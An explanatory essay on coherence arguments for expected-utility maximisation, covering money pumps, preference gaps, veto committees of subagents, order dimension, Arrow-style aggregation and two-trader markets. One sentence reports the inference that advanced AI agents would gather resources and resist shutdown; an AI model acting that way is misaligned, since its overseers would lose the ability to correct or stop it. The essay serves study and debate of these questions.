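# Agents Made of Subagents and the Arguments for Coherent Preferences

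## What coherence arguments require of an agent

A coherence argument draws conclusions about an agent's preferences from the losses that inconsistent choices cause. The usual conclusion is that an agent that never throws away anything it values must choose as if it were maximising the expected value of one utility function, which gives every possible outcome a numerical score. The mathematics comes from mid-twentieth-century decision theory. Since about 2007, writers on artificial intelligence have used it to predict how very capable machines would behave.

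Many agents have parts with preferences of their own. A company acts through directors who want different things, and economists who study bargaining describe a coalition by a list of utility functions, one for each member. Such a part is a subagent if it has some influence on what the whole does. Each subagent may have coherent preferences even though no single utility function fits the whole. Whether such a whole must waste something depends on what the coherence arguments prove, and much of the difficulty lies in a small distinction between two ways of not preferring one thing to another.

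### Preference, indifference and preference gaps

Decision theorists usually start with a single relation, ranking one option at least as high as another, and use it to define the others. An agent strictly prefers X to Y if it ranks X at least as high as Y but not Y at least as high as X. It is indifferent between them if it ranks each at least as high as the other. If it ranks neither at least as high as the other, it has a preference gap between them.

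An agent has no strict preference between two options if it is indifferent between them or if it has a preference gap. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley distinguishes the two cases by whether a slight improvement to one option settles the choice. Someone who cares only about money is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills, and adding an eleventh bill to either pot would make them prefer that pot. A person choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might instead have a preference gap. They prefer neither, and they still prefer neither when a dollar bill is added to the egg, even though the egg with the dollar is better than the egg alone. A large enough sum might close the gap, but the definition doesn't require that any sum would.

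The person has to pick something, but a single pick between the egg and the album is compatible with either attitude, so it doesn't reveal a preference or indifference. The difference appears only over several choices, when the small improvements turn out not to matter.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that if an agent's indifferences all turned into preferential gaps and nothing else changed, the agent would be no easier to exploit. He therefore distinguishes gaps from indifference by their insensitivity to some small changes in the options.

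### The four axioms

The best-known result in this area is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, which assumes four axioms about preferences over lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. There are no preference gaps.
2. Transitivity: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then it ranks X at least as high as Z.
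3. Independence: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, then it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, where the remaining probability goes to the same third lottery in both cases. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.
4. Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X with a small enough chance of Z still beats Y, and some mixture of Z with a small enough chance of X still loses to Y. Nothing is so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.

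An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when

Σ p_X(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o)·u(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery X and the sums run over all outcomes. Both sides are expected utilities. Results of this type are representation theorems. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) gives the general form: behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective, such as a utility function or a probability measure, rationalises it. The "only if" matters here as much as the "if". An agent with even one preference gap violates completeness, so no utility function represents it in this sense.

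Economists doubted completeness long before anyone applied it to machines. In 1962 Robert Aumann called it perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, both as a description of people and as a standard of rationality. Someone might prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, prefer the lottery when the odds are reversed, and be unwilling to name an exact break-even point. Aumann did not think rationality required them to name one. He also showed that, without the axiom, there is still a utility function that gives X a higher number than Y whenever the agent prefers X to Y, but a higher number no longer implies a preference, and many quite different functions fit the same preferences.

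### Money pumps

The theorem does not explain why anyone should obey the axioms. The standard argument is that an agent who violates them is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades, known in advance, that leaves the agent with less than it could have kept.

In Gustafsson's opening example, set in 1955, a dean has three contracts: A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, since in each case the better title costs only $500. But he prefers C to A, since $1,000 is a lot of money. Starting with A, he pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. He now holds the contract he began with, is $60 poorer, and is willing to make the same trades again.

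A candidate who foresaw the later offers could avoid the pump. Suppose, for simplicity, that only the last swap costs anything. He can see that once he holds B he will pay to get back to A, so accepting B means ending up with A minus the fee. He prefers C to that, so he takes C and stops trading.

Gustafsson repairs it by changing the order of the offers. In the dean's-office version of his "Upfront Money Pump", the dean first offers to end the meeting for a fee, with the candidate keeping A. If the candidate declines, the dean offers to swap A for B at no charge, and if he declines again, to swap A for C. Reasoning backwards, the candidate sees that he would take C at the last offer, so at the middle offer he would be choosing between B and C and would take B. At the first offer he is therefore choosing between A minus the fee and B, and he pays as long as he prefers A to B by more than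 the fee. His foresight leads him to pay, even though he could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

One premise of the argument is that an agent should consider only the options still open to it, not those it has already passed up. Another is that preferences are irrational if they would force a loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely. The second premise is reasonable for Gustafsson, who wants to know what rationality requires. It is less useful for predicting what a machine will be like, because the machine may never face a situation that forces the loss.

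The Upfront Money Pump is forcing because the candidate's strict preferences require each losing step. In a non-forcing pump, the preferences permit every losing step but do not require all of them. Preference gaps expose an agent to non-forcing pumps. The agent may trade A for B and then B for a slightly worse version of A, though it could have stopped at B without acting against any preference. Gustafsson also constructs a forcing pump against gaps, using further premises about how a cautious agent plans.

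### Why ruling out cycles is not enough

The money pump in the dean's office is an argument against cycles of strict preference. Transitivity is a stronger condition than the absence of such cycles. Gustafsson gives the example of a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. If she cares only about taste, she is indifferent between one and two and between two and three, but prefers three to one. Her preferences are not transitive, even though they contain no cycle of strict preference.

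A trader who meets her can still make money, at least if she considers each offer by itself. Since she is indifferent between three lumps and two, she will switch to two for a penny, and then to one for a second penny. The trader then charges her ten cents to go back to three, which leaves her eight cents down. The scheme works because a small payment always breaks indifference.

An agent with preference gaps can have preferences that contain no cycle but are still not transitive. Suppose it prefers A to B and B to C, and has a gap between A and C. Starting with C, it will pay a penny for B and another for A, but a small bribe need not persuade it to swap A for C, so the trades never bring it back to where it started. If its preferences were complete, a trader could exploit their lack of transitivity even without a strict cycle.

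A commenter on Thornley's survey proposed another money pump for this agent. The agent first chooses between A and C, and because of the gap it sometimes chooses C. It then pays a penny to trade C for B and another penny to trade B for A, so it ends with A but has lost two pennies it could have kept. Thornley replied that an agent who knows the offers in advance will see that C leads to A minus two pennies, and will choose A at the start. The commenter then added a one-penny fee for choosing A. The agent pays it, because losing one penny is better than losing two. Yet if it were simply choosing between A and C with no fee on either, it would sometimes choose C, so it seems to be paying to have fewer options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, though he noted that the agent never ends up with something it ranks below another thing it could have had. He also granted that the original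 pump seems to work on an agent that does not know the offers in advance, which may be some reason to expect transitive preferences from real machines.

### From money pumps to predictions about machines

The argument that advanced machines will maximise expected utility because an irrational agent could lose money goes back to Stephen Omohundro's 2007 paper *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*. Omohundro presented the von Neumann-Morgenstern result as "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would be dangerous, made the idea widely known. He says that a family of theorems leads to expected utility from different starting points, and that no rival account of choice has nearly as much support.

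The argument needs the notion of a dominated strategy, a course of action worse than another available one in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. In its standard form it has three steps:

1. There are theorems by which any agent not representable as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
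3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as maximising expected utility.

Writers often went on to infer that such agents would gather resources and resist shutdown, but that is a separate inference with its own critics. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) defended a link between coherence and goal-directedness against objections from AI researcher Rohin Shah. She uses "goal-directedness" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain outcomes more likely.

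Thornley disputes the first step by checking what the cited theorems state. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is about axioms and utility functions, not exploitation or dominated strategies. The same is true of the Bolker-Jeffrey theorem and of Savage's theorem, which differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's mainly in deriving the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses from sets of bets, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Cox's theorem is also only about belief.

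The last item on the list, the Complete Class Theorem, is the only one that connects dominated strategies with expected utility. A policy here is a rule for choosing actions based on observations. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. The proof is geometrical. Each policy is represented as a list of numbers, its utility in each circumstance. If no available policy dominates a given one, a flat surface separates the available policies from those that would dominate it, and the slopes of that surface, suitably rescaled, serve as the probabilities. But listing these numbers requires a utility for each circumstance, so the theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley's point is that the proof therefore can't be applied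 to an agent with preference gaps.

Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity and independence assume completeness, as does his argument for continuity, which he himself regards as only almost a money pump. Completeness therefore needs a separate argument, and if that argument fails, the others lose a premise they depend on. Thornley thinks Omohundro's derivation also goes wrong over completeness, because it treats an absence of cycles as transitivity and a transitive ranking as complete.

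### The replies

Many readers thought the survey's title unfair, because the theorems exist and plainly relate to coherence, and authors who summarise a theorem in English seldom list every premise. One commenter offered a small theorem in support. Suppose an agent has a price, positive or negative, for moving from any possible world to any other, and no round trip ever costs it money overall. Then if it would pay to go from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to go from the third back to the first. The theorem is true and derives a conclusion about preferences from a ban on money pumps. Thornley accepted it but replied that it excludes only cycles. As the commenter said, it also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every pair of worlds.

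Another critic observed that a powerful machine might satisfy every axiom except in one trivial case that never comes up. Strictly speaking, no utility function would represent the machine, but nobody worried about AI would need to care. The critic is right, but this is an objection to the conclusion's importance and doesn't make the first step any less doubtful. Thornley's reading of the theorems seems correct, and his critics mostly did not contest it. Apart from the dispute over his title, the remaining question is whether an agent with preference gaps can avoid dominated strategies.

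Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Thornley had confused representation theorems with coherence theorems. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) also distinguishes the two, though it calls them related, and describes representation theorems as starting from assumptions about preferences. Yudkowsky then offered his own arguments for the premises of the Complete Class Theorem. For transitivity, he would charge an agent with cyclic preferences a penny for each trade around the cycle. For completeness, he would wait until the agent had no preference between two goods, then swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, since the agent would have no grounds to object. He concluded that these arguments, combined with the theorem, give at least one coherence theorem.

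Thornley answered that the penny trades exclude only cycles, and that an agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself by refusing anything it ranks below an option it turned down earlier. This did not persuade Yudkowsky, who said that the theorem does not apply to a rock either, because a rock has no preferences. He asked for an example of a powerful agent, one that steers the future, that is neither dominated nor describable in the standard way. Thornley replied that the rock is a poor comparison because it can be described as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. His own example was an arbitrarily powerful agent that prefers A to a slightly worse version of A and has a gap between each of these and B. Yudkowsky wanted to see what such an agent would do given particular observations, and the exchange stalled on that question.

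An incomplete set of preferences does not by itself define an agent, and how well the agent does depends on the rule it uses to choose between options when it has no preference. The thread also contains a broader argument that an agent is dominated if it passes up free money, not only if someone extracts money from it. A defender of incomplete preferences replied that having no preference between an apple and a banana does not stop anyone from trading the apple for the banana plus $10,000. That is true, but the reply covers only large improvements.

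Agents made of subagents provide concrete cases for this dispute. Suppose one member of a pair prefers the egg to the album, the other prefers the album to the egg, and the pair prefers one option to another only when both members do. Both would rather have the egg plus a dollar than the egg alone, but the added dollar doesn't change which item either member prefers. The pair therefore has a preference gap, though each member's own preferences are complete. Other ways of combining members can violate other axioms. A majority vote among three, for example, can produce the dean's cycle. So for each way of combining coherent subagents, one has to ask which axiom the whole agent breaks and what it loses by breaking it.

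## Committees in which every member has a veto

The pair who disagree about the egg and the album prefer one option to another only when both members do. This makes them a small veto committee, a group that makes a change only if no member ends up worse off. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, built a general argument on such groups. He accepts that selection tends to remove agents that waste resources, but concludes only that one can describe each surviving agent as a committee of utility maximisers, whereas others conclude that each has a utility function.

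### A committee choosing pizza

Wentworth's committee chooses among four pizzas: plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and one with both toppings. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, while the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. If each member gives a pizza 1 point for having the topping they want and 0 otherwise, plain cheese scores (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1), and the pizza with both toppings (1, 1).

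The committee ranks one pizza at least as high as another if neither member gives it a lower score. So it prefers both toppings to either one alone, and either one alone to plain cheese. It has a preference gap between pepperoni and mushroom, because swapping either for the other lowers one member's score by a point. It therefore keeps whichever of the two it has. Offering a dollar along with the other pizza doesn't change this if each member cares more about the topping than about the dollar.

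A trader cannot lead this committee through a series of trades that returns it to its original pizza, minus a fee. A member who values money would rank the final position below the starting one. If that member's ranking is complete and transitive, at least one of the trades must make them worse off, and they would veto it. The committee can judge each offer separately, so it needs no foresight. One such member is enough to prevent this loss, even if the others' preferences are incoherent.

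Wentworth's main claim is that the construction also works in reverse. If no series of swaps the agent would make among a finite set of options leads back to where it started, there is a set of complete rankings such that the agent would swap one option for another exactly when every ranking places the second higher.

Whether the claim holds depends on how one reads the arrows. The agent described earlier prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. Its preferences contain no cycle, yet no veto committee has them, because members who all rank A above B and B above C also all rank A above C. Wentworth avoids this problem by defining the agent as preferring A to C whenever some path of arrows leads from C to A. His claim is therefore about rankings that are transitive as well as free of cycles. It doesn't cover an agent that would go from C to A in two steps but refuse to do it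 in one. Thornley and his commenters disagreed about, among other things, whether such an agent must lose anything.

### How many members a ranking needs

The mathematics behind the claim is much older. A partial order is a transitive strict ranking that may leave some pairs unranked, and a linear order is one that ranks every pair. In *Partially Ordered Sets*, Dushnik and Miller (1941) defined the dimension of a partial order, now usually called its order dimension, as the smallest number of linear orders that together give it by unanimity. This means that x is above y in the partial order exactly when x is above y in every one of those linear orders. In Wentworth's terms, the dimension is the size of the smallest committee whose unanimous preferences give the partial order.

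Their proof that such a committee always exists uses a lemma Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930: if a partial order leaves a and b unranked, it can be extended to a linear order with a above b, and to another with b above a. The committee consists of both extensions for each unranked pair. Every member keeps the original preferences, so the committee is unanimous about those, and at least two members disagree on every unranked pair. The committee is finite if there are finitely many options, since there are then finitely many pairs, but otherwise it may have to be infinite.

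This recipe gives far more members than necessary. Take three options, where the agent prefers u1 to u2 and has a gap between p and each of them. If a completion may contain ties, there are five:

- u1 above u2, and u2 above p
- u1 above u2, with p tied with u2
- u1 above p, and p above u2
- u1 tied with p, and both above u2
- p above u1, and u1 above u2

Two members suffice, one who ranks p last and one who ranks it first. Both prefer u1 to u2, but they disagree about how p compares with each. Any committee drawn from this list must include both of them, because a gap between two options requires members who rank those options in opposite orders. Only the ranking with p at the top places p above u1, and only the ranking with p at the bottom places u2 above p. Including any of the other three completions doesn't change the group's preferences, so eight different committees drawn from the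 list produce the same ranking.

The ranking of the four pizzas also requires two members. An example that requires three adds olives and uses only the six pizzas with one or two of the three toppings. Suppose the agent prefers each two-topping pizza to a pizza with just one of those toppings, and has no other preferences. It then has a gap between pepperoni alone and mushroom with olives, so some member must rank pepperoni alone higher. For the same reason, some member must rank mushroom alone above pepperoni with olives, and some member must rank olives alone above pepperoni with mushroom.

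No one can hold two of these opinions, because their rankings would form a cycle. For example, someone who held the opinions about pepperoni and mushroom would rank pepperoni alone above mushroom with olives, mushroom with olives above mushroom alone, mushroom alone above pepperoni with olives, and pepperoni with olives above pepperoni alone. So the committee needs at least three members. Three are enough if each has a different favourite topping, ranks every pizza with that topping above every pizza without it, and otherwise prefers two toppings to one. Dushnik and Miller gave this example in terms of sets, and the same pattern with n toppings needs n members.

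They also found that two members are enough exactly when all the gaps can be filled with preferences that are transitive by themselves. One member then adopts the added preferences and the other adopts their reverse. In *Partial Orders of Dimension 2, Interval Orders, and Interval Graphs*, Baker, Fishburn and Roberts (1970) restated the condition in terms of graphs and applied it to the measurement of preferences.

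The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Dimension of a partially ordered set* records a later theorem of T. Hiraguchi's that an agent never needs more members than there are options in the largest set among which it has no preferences. The agent in the six-pizza example needs three members, which is the maximum the theorem allows. The number is often much lower. For example, an agent with no preferences among twenty options needs only two members, whose rankings are exactly opposite.

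### Gambles

Dushnik and Miller's theorem is not enough when the options include lotteries, because its linear orders need not satisfy independence. A member's ranking of lotteries therefore may not come from any utility function.

A single utility function, like the one in Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), fills the gaps in an agent's preferences. Wentworth's "weak utility" is a simple function of this kind for options without risk. He lists the options so that all the arrows point forward and uses each option's place in the list as its utility. Aumann (1964) reported in a correction that one of his theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

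A set of utility functions avoids the invented preferences. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries are reflexive, transitive and satisfy independence and continuity if and only if there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that the agent ranks lottery p at least as high as lottery q exactly when

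E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected value of u under p. This is a veto committee whose members maximise expected utility. Reflexivity only means that the agent ranks each lottery at least as high as itself. The theorem applies whenever the set of prizes is compact, as any finite set is. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had remarked in 1944 that giving up completeness would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they did not work it out.

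If the pizza scores are utilities, a coin flip between pepperoni and mushroom is worth 0.5 to each member. A lottery with a 60 per cent chance of both toppings and a 40 per cent chance of plain cheese is worth 0.6 to each, so the committee would trade the coin flip for it. The committee would not trade a pepperoni pizza for the lottery, because the utility of the member who wants pepperoni would drop from 1 to 0.6.

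Continuity here is a little stronger than the von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom. If each lottery in one sequence ranks at least as high as its counterpart in another, and both sequences converge, then the first limit must rank at least as high as the second. Lexicographic preferences violate this condition. Someone who cares about safety first, and about money only to break ties, will choose a safer option over a richer one however small the gain in safety, but will choose the richer one when the gain is zero. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) shows that a set of lexicographic preferences cannot have the standard representation by several utility functions.

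Many different sets of utility functions can represent the same preferences. If a third member joins the pizza committee and their utility is the sum of the other two members' utilities, the committee's preferences over lotteries stay the same, because the new member finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever both of the others do. Dubra and colleagues proved more generally that two sets of utility functions represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same functions through weighted sums with non-negative weights, added constants and limits.

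### Uncertain beliefs, and Wentworth's conjecture

An agent is path-dependent if its preferences depend on how it reached its current state. In Wentworth's example, an agent prefers New York to Boston if it has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if it has come from Philadelphia. Wentworth conjectured but did not prove that, with uncertainty included, any path-dependent agent that cannot be exploited can be represented as a committee of Bayesian utility maximisers, each with its own probabilities and utilities.

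*The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) had already given much of an answer. It studied bets whose prizes depend on an unknown state of the world, and dropped completeness from the usual axioms. The remaining axioms yield a set of functions v(s, c), each giving a value to receiving consequence c in state s. The agent prefers one bet to another, or is indifferent between them, exactly when every function gives the first bet at least as high a total across states.

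A Bayesian's function is the product of a probability for the state and a utility for the consequence, v(s, c) = p(s)·u(c), with the same u in every state. These functions need not have this form. Suppose a member values an umbrella highly in the rain and little in the sun. The function v alone doesn't show whether this member thinks rain is likely or just finds umbrellas more useful when it rains. With the usual axiom that preferences among prizes should not depend on the state, Nau could prove only that at least one function in the set has the Bayesian form.

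Nau gives an example with three states and three prizes in which it matters whether utilities can vary with the state. Every Bayesian who agrees with a short list of preferences must assign a particular bet an expected utility of at least 0.564. The usual axioms guarantee only 0.5, because they also admit committee members whose utilities do vary. Nau therefore adds an axiom. Suppose a comparison between two bets holds when a pair of fixed lotteries comes into play on some event that the agent considers possible. Then it must also hold when a randomising device with some known positive probability brings them into play instead. With this axiom, a committee of Bayesians represents the preferences.

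That result proves that the committee exists if there are finitely many states and prizes and the agent satisfies Nau's axioms. But Wentworth wanted to start from the assumption that nobody can exploit the agent, and no one in this line of work derives Nau's axioms from that. Gustafsson's money pump for independence doesn't help, because it assumes completeness. Path-dependence is another obstacle, because Nau's axioms apply to preferences over every possible bet, while a path-dependent agent may never get to choose between two of its own histories. So the conjecture is still open in the form that matters for arguments about exploitation.

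### Why dropping completeness leads to vetoes

Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining individual rankings gives one reason to expect a veto for every member rather than some other rule. Arrow considered rules that turn several people's complete, transitive rankings of at least three options into one ranking for the group. He required a rule to work for any combination of individual rankings, to rank x above y if everyone does, and to rank x and y based only on how the individuals rank those two. If the group's ranking must also be complete and transitive, the only rules left are dictatorships, in which one person's strict preferences always decide.

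Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, kept all of Arrow's conditions except completeness of the group's ranking. He proved that there is then exactly one oligarchy, a set of people whose unanimous strict preferences the group must adopt and each of whom has a veto. If any member strictly prefers x to y, the group cannot rank y at least as high as x. So when two members have opposite strict preferences between x and y, the group leaves the pair unranked.

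The proof starts from the smallest set of people who can always get their way when they agree. Suppose one of them, Ann, prefers x to y, but the group ranks y at least as high as x. Suppose also that there is a third option, w. Ann and any members of the set who share her preference place w between x and y, the rest of the set put w below both, and everyone outside the set puts w above y. Everyone in the set prefers x to w, so the group does too, and by transitivity it also prefers y to w. But the only people who prefer y to w are the members of the set who do not share Ann's preference. They have prevailed against everyone else on this pair, and under Arrow's conditions a group that can do this on one pair can do it on all pairs. They therefore form a smaller set with the same power, which contradicts the assumption that the original set was the smallest.

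Dropping completeness does not by itself give everyone a veto, because the oligarchy may still consist of one person. Weymark gets the full veto committee by adding two conditions. The rule must treat all individuals alike, and it must rank x at least as high as y whenever everyone does, and strictly higher if someone also prefers x. The only rule left ranks x at least as high as y exactly when every individual does, which is how Wentworth's committee decides. Arrow's conditions exclude rules that weigh how strongly people feel, so the theorem does not support vetoes in a group whose members can compare their gains and losses.

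One could instead keep completeness and require only strict preference to be transitive. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that this also leads to an oligarchy, but disagreement then produces indifference. A pizza committee run this way would be indifferent between pepperoni and mushroom, and between mushroom and pepperoni with extra cheese, but would prefer pepperoni with extra cheese to plain pepperoni if both members did. Its indifference, like the coffee drinker's over lumps of sugar, would not be transitive. Weymark points out that if no individual is ever indifferent, the same options are unbeaten under both rules. In that case, someone who sees only that the group always picks an unbeaten option can't tell whether disagreement makes the group indifferent or leaves its preferences incomplete.

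### Keep what you have, or either will do

If an agent's ranking doesn't compare two options, the ranking alone doesn't determine what the agent does when it has to choose between them. Wentworth assumes that the agent keeps what it has, so the pizza committee won't trade a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one, or the reverse. On another common reading, either option is acceptable, so the agent may keep what it has or switch.

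Whether the agent can lose by trading depends on which of these readings applies. If the committee may take either option when its members disagree, it is vulnerable to the non-forcing pump unless it follows some further rule, such as remembering what it gave up. If it keeps what it has, it refuses the pump's first swap and so can't be exploited this way. But it also refuses some combinations of trades that would benefit every member. Wentworth's later essay *Why Not Subagents?* reconsiders the case for committees.

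The veto rule can leave a committee's first choice undetermined. If a committee is ordering pizza and the default is plain cheese, it might accept either pepperoni or mushroom even though its members disagree about which is better. Once it has one, some member will veto switching to the other. Two committees with identical members can therefore end up refusing each other's pizza because a waiter read out the menu in a different order.

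Wentworth's main reason for his reading is path-dependence. He handles the traveller by splitting New York into two states, New York reached from Washington and New York reached from Philadelphia. They differ in a hidden state, an internal variable that affects choices but is not visible in the options. In a market, the distribution of wealth is such a variable. Wentworth describes the traveller as preferring to stay put, but no move leads directly from one version of New York to the other, so the traveller has not refused a swap. Such cases show that preferences can have gaps, but they don't show what an agent would do if someone offered it the swap.

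### Whether the members exist

Wentworth also took the argument to give a theoretical basis for the idea that a human mind contains many subagents with competing wants, which negotiate over what the person does. He would bet that a complete scan of a human brain would show several optimisers instead of one.

The representation theorem doesn't support that bet. Its proof constructs the members from the ranking by writing down two opposed rankings for every gap, whatever caused the gap. Someone who has never thought about whether the egg is worth more than the album has a gap, and so does a program that ran out of time before it could compare them. The proof produces a committee for each, though neither contains two parties to a disagreement. The theorem also doesn't determine how many members there would be. Eight committees fit the three-option example, and one can add members to a committee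 facing lotteries without changing any preference. Similarly, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't show that a person whose preferences satisfy the axioms calculates expected utilities.

One commenter on the essay doubted that unanimity was the right model of a mind, since a majority of subagents might decide what gets attention. Another replied that the rule needn't be literal, because a mind looks like a committee that must agree if one counts only the subagents strong enough to block a given decision. Counting this way makes the model fit almost any mind, because one picks the members after seeing which subagents could have blocked the decision.

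One can still defend the committee as a description of behaviour, as economists do when they say that people act as if they maximised utility. Anything that follows from the ranking alone, such as the absence of cycles, then holds whether or not the members are real. But a prediction that the members will bargain, or that one will deceive the others, needs real subagents, and the evidence for those has to come from something other than the ranking. With a company, we have such evidence because we can identify and question the directors without first looking at the company's decisions, and if one resigns, the company starts accepting changes that only that director used to block.

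## Why a market has no single utility function

The members of a market, like the directors of a company, can be identified without studying what the group decides. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth recalls that his interest began when he asked what utility function the world's financial markets have, if nobody can exploit them. He concluded that they don't have one, because what a market buys depends on how it reached its current state.

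### Splitting a state by its history

Wentworth's traveller ranks New York and Boston differently depending on whether she came from Washington or Philadelphia. *Why Subagents?* splits New York in two as one step of a general method called state splitting. Wherever preferences depend on the route to a state, the method replaces that state with a separate one for each route, and repeats this until preferences no longer depend on the route.

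Splitting New York and Boston according to whether the traveller came through Washington or Philadelphia gives four states. The traveller prefers New York to Boston after Washington but Boston to New York after Philadelphia, and has a preference gap between any state in the first pair and any state in the second. If only New York were split, Boston would rank below New York after Washington and above New York after Philadelphia. Transitivity would then rank the first New York state above the second, although the traveller can never choose between them.

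A committee of two members, each with a veto, represents the repaired ranking. Both members share the traveller's preferences within each pair, but one ranks the Washington pair above the Philadelphia pair and the other ranks it below.

In a market, the distribution of wealth plays the same role as the previous city. Traders don't spontaneously give their wealth to each other, so Wentworth says the market has no preference between two distributions and keeps the one it has.

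### Two traders and 100 dollars

Suppose a market consists of two traders, Maya and Tom, who buy apples and bread from outsiders. Maya spends 80 per cent of her wealth on apples, Tom spends 20 per cent of his on apples, and each spends the rest on bread. Each maximises a utility function. With a apples and b loaves, Maya's utility is 0.8 ln a + 0.2 ln b, and Tom's is 0.2 ln a + 0.8 ln b.

Maya and Tom have $100 between them, and each good costs $1. If they have $50 each, Maya spends $40 on apples and Tom spends $10, for a total of $50. If Maya has $80 and Tom has $20, Maya spends $64 on apples and Tom spends $4, for a total of $68. The prices and the total budget are the same, but the purchases differ. A single ranking with a unique best bundle for each budget would give the same purchases both times.

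Changing the prices as well rules out the possibility that the pair is a single agent that is indifferent between the two bundles. Suppose both goods cost $1 on Monday and Maya has $80, so the pair buys 68 apples and 32 loaves. On Tuesday an apple costs $0.80, a loaf costs $1.25, and Tom has the $80, so the pair buys 40 apples and 54.4 loaves. Each day's bundle would have cost $94.40 on the other day, so each day the pair passed up a bundle it could have bought with $5.60 left over. To make both choices, an agent that always wants more of both goods would have to prefer each bundle to the other, which the weak axiom of revealed preference forbids.

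Even so, if Maya and Tom start from an efficient division, one that neither could improve on without hurting the other, no outsider can use voluntary trades to leave them with less of both goods between them. Each accepts only trades that leave them at least as well off. If they ended up with less of both goods, they could have chosen that final division themselves at the start and had goods left over, so the first division would not have been efficient.

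An outsider who could also move wealth between Tom and Maya could exploit them. Starting with Monday's bundle, the outsider gives Tom 80 per cent of the wealth and trades with the pair at Tuesday's prices, then gives Maya 80 per cent and trades at Monday's prices. The pair ends with about 60.6 apples and 28.5 loaves, 11 per cent less of each than they started with. Both accept every trade, but each would refuse the transfer that makes him or her poorer.

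Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, discusses a similar market in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), which reconstructs a debate with Wentworth. The market accepts 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms when one trader is rich, and refuses the same trade when the other is. The example mistakenly swaps the proportions in which the two traders would hold peppers and mushrooms at its stated price of three peppers per mushroom. With the right proportions, both would refuse the offered 2.5 peppers per mushroom.

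The conclusion still holds in the apple market. Suppose the market has 100 apples and 100 loaves. If Maya owns nearly all of them, the market won't give up an apple for two loaves, because an apple is worth about four loaves to her. It will make that trade if Tom owns nearly all of them, because an apple is worth only about a quarter of a loaf to him.

### When a group buys like one person

A representative agent is an imaginary consumer whose purchases match those of a whole group. Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015) trace the earliest results on when one exists to Antonelli in 1886, though the best-known condition comes from W. M. Gorman's papers of 1953 and 1961. It concerns indirect utility, the highest utility a consumer can reach at given prices p with given wealth w_i. The group's purchases depend only on prices and total wealth, however that wealth is divided, when each consumer's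 indirect utility has the form

v_i(p, w_i) = a_i(p) + b(p)·w_i,

with the same b for everyone. Oyama (2025), in *Aggregate Demand*, derives the group's purchases from this form and notes that no other form will do. In effect, everyone must spend an extra dollar in the same way. This happens if everyone puts all extra money into the same good, or if everyone divides their spending in the same proportions at every level of wealth. Maya would spend 80 cents of an extra dollar on apples, while Tom would spend 20, so they fail the condition.

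They could still act as one consumer if they followed a fixed rule for dividing their wealth. If they pooled it and always gave Maya 80 per cent, they would spend 68 per cent of any budget on apples, just like a consumer with utility 0.68 ln a + 0.32 ln b. Oyama proves more generally that a group has a utility function if it always divides its wealth to maximise some measure of social welfare. This function gives each bundle the highest welfare the group could reach by sharing it out. The rule works because wealth shares no longer depend on the past. Traders might bind themselves to such a rule by contract, but ordinary buying and selling doesn't impose one.

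A commenter on the dialogue lists *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (Jackson and Yariv, 2018) among the relevant literature, but the paper requires more of a representative agent than having a utility function. The agent's function must come from the same family as the functions of the people it represents, and its utility from the average bundle must equal the weighted average of their utilities. When people consume separately, this is possible only if utility is linear in the goods, which excludes nearly every function that economists use. The theorem doesn't rule out a group having some other utility function.

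### Prices also move wealth

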